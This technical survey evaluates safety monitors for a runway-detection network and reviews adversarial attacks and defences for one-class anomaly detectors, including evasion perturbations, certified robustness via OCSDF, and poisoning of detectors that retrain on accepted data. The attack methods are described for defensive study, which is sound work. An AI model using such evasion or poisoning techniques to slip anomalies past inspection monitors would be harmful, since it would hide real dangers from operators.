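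Dario and colleagues tested three monitors of a neural network that locates the runway in images taken during landing. A domain monitor checked that the aircraft's position and attitude were within the limits for a normal approach. An input monitor, a very simple one-class envelope, checked that the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges were within the range of the training images. A model monitor drew boxes around the network's internal values during correct detections in training, and rejected detections whose values fell outside them.

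By a strict criterion, the network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images. The first three numeric columns give percentages of all images, and the last is calculated from them.

| Monitor | Errors refused | Errors accepted | Correct results refused | Share of refusals that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| Input | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| Model | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38% |
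| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24% |

Together, the monitors roughly halved accepted errors, to 10.5% of all images, but they also refused 41% of the images. Refusing 41% at random would have done nearly as well, reducing accepted errors to 12.0%. The network was still wrong on 18% of the images that the monitors accepted. It was hardly more likely to be wrong on images that the input monitor refused than on images in general. The model monitor was more selective, presumably because it uses the network's response to the image.

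The input monitor was also erratic on corrupted images. With mild noise, it rejected 99.8% of the images, although the network was right on 68%. Under a moderate "frosted" blur, the network was wrong on 39% of images, and the monitor accepted 85% of those errors. Dario and colleagues argue that frequent rejections are tolerable when corruption is rare, but conclude that their monitors reject too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems.

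These tests treat every image separately. A landing aircraft takes many images in succession, so it could ignore an occasional refusal and wait for the next image. That would not help in fog, which can last for the whole approach.

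## Adversarial inputs against one-class detectors

A supplier might alter a detector's input so that a cracked part passes inspection, and a saboteur might do so to stop a healthy production line. Researchers have studied such attacks mainly on deep detectors for images, where tiny changes often make anomalies score as more normal than the normal images.

### Two errors and an inverted ranking

An attacker can try to make the detector accept an anomaly, which hides a danger, or reject a normal input, which can halt a machine unnecessarily.

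Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, criticise earlier detectors for rejecting normal inputs that somebody has altered, because this causes needless alarms. Whether such a rejection is an error is debatable, since an operator who wants to know about tampering might welcome the alarm. However, anyone who can trigger alarms at will can also shut the system down.

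An attacker who can alter both normal inputs and anomalies can push the AUROC far below 50%. Suppose every normal input has an abnormality score of 1 and every anomaly a score of 2, giving an AUROC of 100%. If the attacker can move each score by 0.6, the normal inputs rise to 1.6, the anomalies fall to 1.4 and the AUROC drops to 0%. A shift of just over half the gap therefore reverses the ranking, whereas an attacker who can alter only the anomalies would have to move them by more than the full gap of 1.

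Published tests usually alter both normal and anomalous inputs, which requires a more powerful attacker than a supplier who controls only the defective parts. The operator cannot counter these attacks by inverting the scores, because the detector would then misclassify unaltered inputs.

### Attacks on deep detectors

Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection*, compared detectors on CIFAR-10, treating each class in turn as normal and the other nine as anomalies. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4/255 of its range (an $\ell_\infty$ budget). The table gives the average AUROC without an attack and under AutoAttack.

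| Detector | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 64.8% | 16.6% |
| PatchCore | 68.3% | 2.5% |
| Transformaly | 98.3% | 2.4% |
| PrincipaLS | 58.3% | 29.6% |
| OCSDF | 58.7% | 26.9% |
| COBRA | 83.7% | 65.9% |

PatchCore and Transformaly use features from networks trained on large image collections. PrincipaLS adjusts a network's internal representation to make it less sensitive to perturbations, and OCSDF limits how fast the score can change. PrincipaLS and OCSDF are meant to resist attacks, but both scored below 50% AUROC, which is what a detector would get by giving every image the same score. COBRA, the study's own method, scored 60.7% under Adaptive AutoAttack, a method related to AutoAttack. The attack on the other five detectors is called AutoAttack in one part of the study and Adaptive AutoAttack in another.

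Deep SVDD is vulnerable because its training pulls the features of normal images towards a centre without limiting how far a small change to an image can move them. Its AUROC was 16.6% in one test and only 8.7% under a PGD attack with 1,000 steps. The robust methods did better on simpler images. On MNIST under AutoAttack, PrincipaLS had an AUROC of 77.3% and OCSDF 66.2%.

Some of the study's other figures are hard to believe. Under PGD, COBRA's AUROC rose from 92.8% to 96.4% on MNIST and from 60.7% to 84.9% on photographs of carpet. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so a competent attack should never improve the score. Either the attack failed in these cases or the figures are wrong. In any case, a score under attack is only an upper bound on worst-case performance.

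### Training on artificial anomalies

Adversarial training needs examples from both sides of the boundary, but a one-class detector is trained only on normal ones. COBRA creates anomalies by distorting normal images, for instance by cutting out a patch and pasting it elsewhere, shuffling tiles or blurring heavily. It discards any distorted image that still resembles the normal data. Training then perturbs both the normal and the distorted images, pulls mildly altered copies of the same image together in feature space, and pushes each image away from its own distorted version.

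The artificial anomalies alone did not protect the detector. When Mirzaei and colleagues left out the perturbations, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 94.3% on clean images and 1.7% under attack. With the perturbations, it was 83.7% and 62.3%.

The protection also weakens sharply as the attack budget grows. On MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of industrial products and materials, COBRA scored 89.1% without an attack, 75.1% at a budget of 2/255, 56.1% at 4/255 and 34.2% at 8/255.

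*RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2024) generates more realistic anomalies from text. If the normal class is "screw", the method finds related words such as "nail" and adds descriptions of defects such as "broken screw". An image generator partly obscures a normal image with random noise, then rebuilds it to match one of these descriptions. The method discards results that still match the normal label and adversarially trains a classifier to separate the normal images from the remaining generated ones. The classifier's output for the "outlier" class is the abnormality score.

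RODEO's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 87.4% without an attack and 69.3% under AutoAttack at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, twice the budget in the previous table. Under PGD at the same budget, RODEO scored 70.2% and COBRA, which was trained for a budget of 4/255, scored 47.4%. On MVTec AD, COBRA did better than RODEO, which scored 61.5% on clean images and 14.2% under AutoAttack at 2/255. Perhaps text descriptions can be used to generate good examples of other kinds of object but not of small manufacturing defects, which cutting and pasting imitates better.

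A simple calculation illustrates the case for training on artificial anomalies close to the normal data. Suppose normal readings follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and real anomalies follow the same distribution with its mean at 4. The detector trains on artificial anomalies instead of real ones and places its boundary halfway between them and the normal data. An attacker can move any reading by 0.5.

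| Centre of the artificial anomalies | Boundary | Normal readings rejected | Real anomalies accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 31% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 8 | 4 | 0.02% | 69% |

If artificial anomalies are too far from the normal data, the detector can accept real anomalies that lie closer. The RODEO study proves that, for small attacks, total error increases when the artificial anomalies are moved farther from the normal data than the real ones are. Its theorem does not cover artificial anomalies that are too close to the normal data, which cause false alarms. The artificial anomalies also need to be varied. If they all lie above the normal readings, the detector is not trained to reject a reading far below normal.

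In RODEO's tests, the benefit of generated anomalies depended on the images. On CIFAR-10, replacing them with ordinary ImageNet photographs lowered the AUROC under PGD only from 70.2% to 69.3%. On head CT scans, the same replacement lowered it from 68.6% to 1.3%. An existing photo collection is therefore a good substitute when the normal data are also everyday photographs. Hayashi and colleagues objected that other methods do not learn from one class alone, and the same is true of RODEO, because its generator relies on a model trained on 67 million images.

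### Robust features and few-shot inspection

A detector can also reuse robust features from a network trained for another task. ZARND, the detector in *Killing It with Zero-Shot* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025), uses a network already trained on ImageNet to resist adversarial attacks. It adds up the distances from an image's features to those of the nearest normal training images, and needs no further training.

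With an ordinary pre-trained network, ZARND had an AUROC of 93.9% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.0% under attack. With a robust network, it scored 89.7% on clean images and 60.6% under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 4/255. It did worse on MVTec AD, scoring 71.6% on clean images and 28.8% under attack with perturbations of up to 2/255.

Attack strength also affects these results. ZARND scored 62.4% on CIFAR-10 in one study, under a 100-step PGD attack from one starting point, but 56.0% in the COBRA study, which used 1,000 steps and ten starting points. The two studies report identical PGD scores for PrincipaLS and OCSDF on four datasets despite the different number of steps, so one of the descriptions is probably wrong. The same researchers led the COBRA, RODEO and ZARND studies, so independent comparisons would be welcome.

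In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, Khan and Krawczyk (2025) studied factory inspection with one to eight normal reference images. Their detector divides each image into patches and uses DINOv2, a large pre-trained vision network, to compute features for each patch. A patch's score is its distance to the most similar reference patch, and the image's score is the average of the highest 1% of its patch scores.

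The defence scores several copies of the image, each shifted by a few pixels, and takes the median score for each patch. This works because an adversarial perturbation is tuned to the exact positions of the patches. The defence also trains a small network on altered copies of the reference images to restore perturbed features to their clean values. The table gives the AUROC with four reference images and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The adaptive attack takes the defence into account.

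| Dataset | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, with defence | Adaptive attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 97.5% | 25.8% | 76.2% | 67.1% |
| VisA | 91.2% | 24.9% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| MPDD | 78.7% | 32.1% | 59.4% | 55.4% |

The defence clearly helps and barely affects results on clean MVTec AD images. Khan and Krawczyk conclude that the adaptive test rules out a false appearance of robustness, but that conclusion seems too strong. On VisA, the adaptive attack did slightly less damage than the simpler one despite having more information, so it evidently missed some harmful changes.

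Khan and Krawczyk compare their 76.2% with COBRA's 75.1%, but COBRA's figure is for a perturbation budget of only 2/255. At 8/255, the COBRA study reports 34.2%, though under a much longer attack.

Only some of these methods still use a margin. COBRA is designed to enlarge a hidden margin between normal and distorted images, but nothing converts that margin into a distance between images. RODEO uses a classifier's output, and its training enforces robustness within a perturbation budget without measuring distances to the boundary. ZARND and the few-shot detector measure distances to normal examples in feature space and do not maximise any margin. None of these four methods provides a certificate, but OCSDF does because it is built around a distance in input space.

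### Learning the distance to the edge of normal data

OCSDF stands for One Class Signed Distance Function. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Béthune, Novello and colleagues, 2023) defines the signed distance $S(x)$ as the $\ell_2$ distance from an input $x$ to the edge of the region that normal data occupy, with a positive sign inside the region and a negative sign outside. If normal readings run from 0 to 10, a reading of 3 has a signed distance of 3 and a reading of $-2$ has a signed distance of $-2$. A higher $S(x)$ therefore means a more normal input, the reverse of an abnormality score.

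A signed distance cannot change by more than the input does, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. OCSDF approximates the signed distance with a network $f$ designed to obey the same limit. Its weights preserve lengths as far as possible, and its activation function only sorts its inputs, so no layer can increase the distance between two inputs.

Training labels normal inputs $y = 1$ and artificial negatives $y = -1$, and minimises the average of

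$$\lambda \max(0,\, m - y f(x)) - y f(x).$$

The part multiplied by $\lambda$ is a hinge loss, which is zero only when normal inputs score at least $m$ and negatives score at most $-m$. The other part lowers the total loss as scores move further from zero. In an ordinary network, training could increase these scores without limit, but here the distance limits how fast a score can grow.

Suppose the negatives fill a large box around the normal data, except for a gap of width $2m$. Béthune and colleagues prove that the best network then satisfies

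$$f(x) = S(x) + m$$

on both the normal data and the negatives. With $m = 0.1$ and normal readings from 0 to 10, the score is 3.1 at 3, 0.1 at the edge and $-1.9$ at $-2$.

The theorem is stated for any positive $\lambda$, but it holds only when $\lambda$ is large enough. For example, if the normal readings are evenly spread and 90% of the negatives lie above them, the best score peaks at 1 instead of 5 when $\lambda$ is close to zero. This should be less of a problem in the experiments, which used values of 100 to 1,000.

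The choice of negatives also matters, because random points in a high-dimensional box almost never look normal, but most are too far from the normal data to help locate its boundary. OCSDF starts with random points and moves them towards the current boundary, using the network's slope to set the direction and length of each step. If the slope is 1, a point with a score of $-5$ is at least 4 away from any point with a score of $-1$, so a step of 4 cannot overshoot. Each point stops a random fraction of the way there, which spreads the negatives out. Training alternates between updating the network and generating new negatives.

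Without a limit on the Lipschitz constant, this procedure estimates distance poorly. Béthune and colleagues trained ordinary networks with the same kind of negatives on five simple two-dimensional datasets. The steepest slopes they measured at training points ranged from 27 to 1,421.

### Certified AUROC

If an attacker can change any input by an $\ell_2$ distance of at most $\epsilon$, a normal input's score can fall by at most $\epsilon$ and an anomaly's score can rise by at most $\epsilon$. The gap between them therefore shrinks by at most $2\epsilon$, and the detector still ranks the pair correctly if the original gap was larger than $2\epsilon$. The certified AUROC is the share of normal-anomaly pairs with such a gap.

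Suppose two normal inputs score 0.5 and 0.2, and two anomalies score 0.3 and $-0.4$. The four gaps (normal score minus anomaly score) are 0.2, 0.9, $-0.1$ and 0.6. Three are positive, so the AUROC is 75%. With $\epsilon = 0.15$, only the gaps of 0.9 and 0.6 exceed $2\epsilon = 0.3$, so the certified AUROC is 50%.

For continuous scores, let $p_1$ be the density of the normal inputs' scores and $F_0(t)$ the share of anomalies that score below $t$. The certified AUROC is

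$$\int F_0(t - 2\epsilon)\,p_1(t)\,dt = \int F_0(t)\,p_1(t + 2\epsilon)\,dt.$$

The published formula has a sign error in the term $p_1(t - 2\epsilon)$. The error moves the normal scores away from the anomalies, so a stronger attack would appear to improve the detector. In the small example, it would give 100% instead of 50%. The published results fall as $\epsilon$ grows, so the calculation behind them presumably used the correct sign.

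The table shows these certificates next to the results of PGD attacks. The certified figures are averages over ten runs, while the attacks on OCSDF used a single run.

| $\ell_2$ radius | MNIST: OCSDF certified | MNIST: OCSDF attacked | MNIST: Deep SVDD attacked | CIFAR-10: OCSDF certified | CIFAR-10: OCSDF attacked | CIFAR-10: Deep SVDD attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 93.2% | 93.2% | 90.2% | 53.1% | 59.0% | 54.4% |
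| 16/255 | 89.9% | 92.8% | 89.7% | 48.8% | 58.2% | 46.5% |
| 36/255 | 78.4% | 91.8% | 88.2% | 38.4% | 56.7% | 28.4% |
| 72/255 | 57.5% | 89.8% | 84.5% | 22.5% | 53.9% | 9.2% |

Without an attack, OCSDF's AUROC was 95.5% on MNIST and 57.4% on CIFAR-10. At a perturbation radius of 72/255, or 0.28, its average certified AUROC on MNIST fell to 57.5%. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the 784 pixels, changes each pixel by about 0.01 on the same scale. The certified AUROC at this radius varied widely by digit: it was 96.2% when the normal class was 0 or 1, but 14.1% when it was 2.

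The certificate assumes that the attacker alters both inputs in every pair. If the attacker can alter only anomalies, the gap shrinks by $\epsilon$ instead of $2\epsilon$, so the guarantee at 72/255 equals the one listed for 36/255, which is 78.4% on MNIST.

The gap between the certified and attacked figures is wide partly because the network's slope is usually much less than 1. Béthune and colleagues report that on images the average slope is hard to raise above 0.3. With a slope of 0.3, an attack of 72/255 would move the scores about as far as the certificate allows for 22/255, which would leave an AUROC of about 87% on MNIST. The measured AUROC under attack was 89.8%. A slope well below 1 keeps the certificate valid but makes the score a poor estimate of the actual distance.

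The attacks may also have missed harmful changes. Béthune and colleagues' attack left OCSDF at 39.8% on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1. AutoAttack reduced it to 26.9% within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, although every change within that budget has an $\ell_2$ length of at most 0.87 and was therefore also allowed in the first attack. The two studies trained separate networks, which may explain part of the difference.

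The same bound lets the operator of a monitor in service compensate for an attack by raising the acceptance threshold by the attacker's budget. If the operator would otherwise accept any score above 0.2 and the budget is 0.3, raising the threshold to 0.5 ensures that any anomaly the original threshold would have rejected is still rejected after the attack. The higher threshold also causes a false alarm for every unaltered normal input that scores between 0.2 and 0.5.

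### A certified distance can be the wrong distance

OCSDF's main problem on photographs is weak detection even without an attack. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 is 57.4%, below the 64.8% of a one-class SVM. When Béthune and colleagues trained it on cats and tested it on dogs, it barely exceeded 55%. Tuning the margin for each class raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 62.1%, but this requires examples of the other classes.

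Pixel distance is a poor way to tell normal photographs from defective ones. In a 32 by 32 pixel picture of alternating black (0) and white (1) columns, shifting the pattern sideways by one pixel changes every pixel completely, an $\ell_2$ distance of 32, although a person would call it the same pattern. A scratch that covers ten pixels changes the picture by at most 3.2. If the normal region includes shifted patterns and everything in between, many defects may also fall inside it or very close to its edge. The certificate correctly limits how much an attacker can change the score, but the score has little to do with whether the picture is normal.

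Distance may be more meaningful for tabular data, once someone has chosen the relative scale of the measurements. On 19 tabular datasets, OCSDF had an average rank of 7.1 among 15 methods, compared with 7.5 for the one-class SVM and 11.2 for Deep SVDD. The comparison favoured OCSDF somewhat, because the researchers reported the best of four settings of $m$. The training data also included unlabelled anomalies, so this was not a strict one-class test.

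### Kernel one-class machines

None of these studies attacked a kernel one-class SVM, and there appears to be little direct evidence on such attacks. The closest evidence comes from two-class SVMs, which attackers have evaded even without knowing the exact classifier. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* uses the gradient of a kernel score to evade detection. A one-class SVM's score is also a smooth sum of kernel values, so there is little reason to expect it to be immune, but the two-class success rates can't be assumed to apply to it.

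A one-class machine with a Gaussian kernel rejects inputs that are far from all its training data, because its score there approaches zero, which is below the threshold. This is an advantage over a two-class machine, which may accept such inputs. An attacker therefore has to make an anomaly resemble the normal data, which is difficult for a gross fault but easy for a slight one. Making the machine reject a normal input can be even easier, because some normal inputs lie almost on the boundary.

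A one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel can provide certificates, although Béthune and colleagues write that the methods they compared with OCSDF cannot. Each kernel value changes by at most about $0.86/s$ per unit of change in the input, where $s$ is the kernel width. The weights on the kernel values add up to 1, so the same limit applies to the whole score. If each input is perturbed by at most $\epsilon$, any pair whose scores differ by more than $1.72\,\epsilon/s$ therefore keeps its order. The share of all pairs that are correctly ranked with such a gap is a certified AUROC. With $s = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.28$, the required gap is 0.048. Whether the guarantee is useful depends on the spread of the scores, which an operator could check without running any attacks.

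### Moving the envelope through its training data

An attacker who cannot get an anomaly past the current envelope may try to move the envelope. This is possible when a monitor retrains on data it has accepted, as many do to keep up with drift. Each planted input looks normal enough to pass, but together they deliberately shift the envelope, as the slowly warming bearing does by accident.

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), Kloft and Laskov analysed poisoning attacks on a simple detector that accepts inputs within a fixed distance of the average of its training data. They found that poisoning is effective if nothing constrains the attacker, but that suitable external constraints put a strict upper limit on what the attacker can gain.

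A short calculation shows why a limit on the attacker's share of the data is so useful. Let the detector accept inputs within a radius $R$ of its centre, and let each accepted input pull the centre slightly towards itself. If the attacker supplies all the new data, the centre can keep moving indefinitely. If the attacker supplies only a share $q$, the genuine inputs pull the centre back, and the pull grows as it moves away. The two effects balance on average when the centre has moved by

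$$\frac{q}{1-q}\,R.$$

With a share of 5% this is about $0.05R$, and with 20% it is $0.25R$. The limit assumes that the detector keeps accepting the genuine inputs. If the shift makes it reject many of them, the rejected inputs no longer pull the centre back, so the operator should stop retraining when false alarms increase.

The parameter $\nu$ of a one-class SVM gives no comparable protection. It caps the share of training points left outside the envelope, so if planted points make up 6% of the training set and $\nu$ is 5%, the envelope has to accept some of them. With a larger $\nu$, the envelope could exclude them all, but it would also exclude more genuine data. If the share of planted points is smaller, whether the envelope accepts them depends on where they lie and on the kernel width, since a narrow kernel can form a separate accepted region around them.

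Robustness to altered inputs does not protect against poisoned training data, because OCSDF would certify distances from the edge of the poisoned data just as accurately as from the edge of clean data. A better safeguard is to run the original envelope alongside the updated one, as for slow wear, and to investigate inputs that only the updated one accepts.
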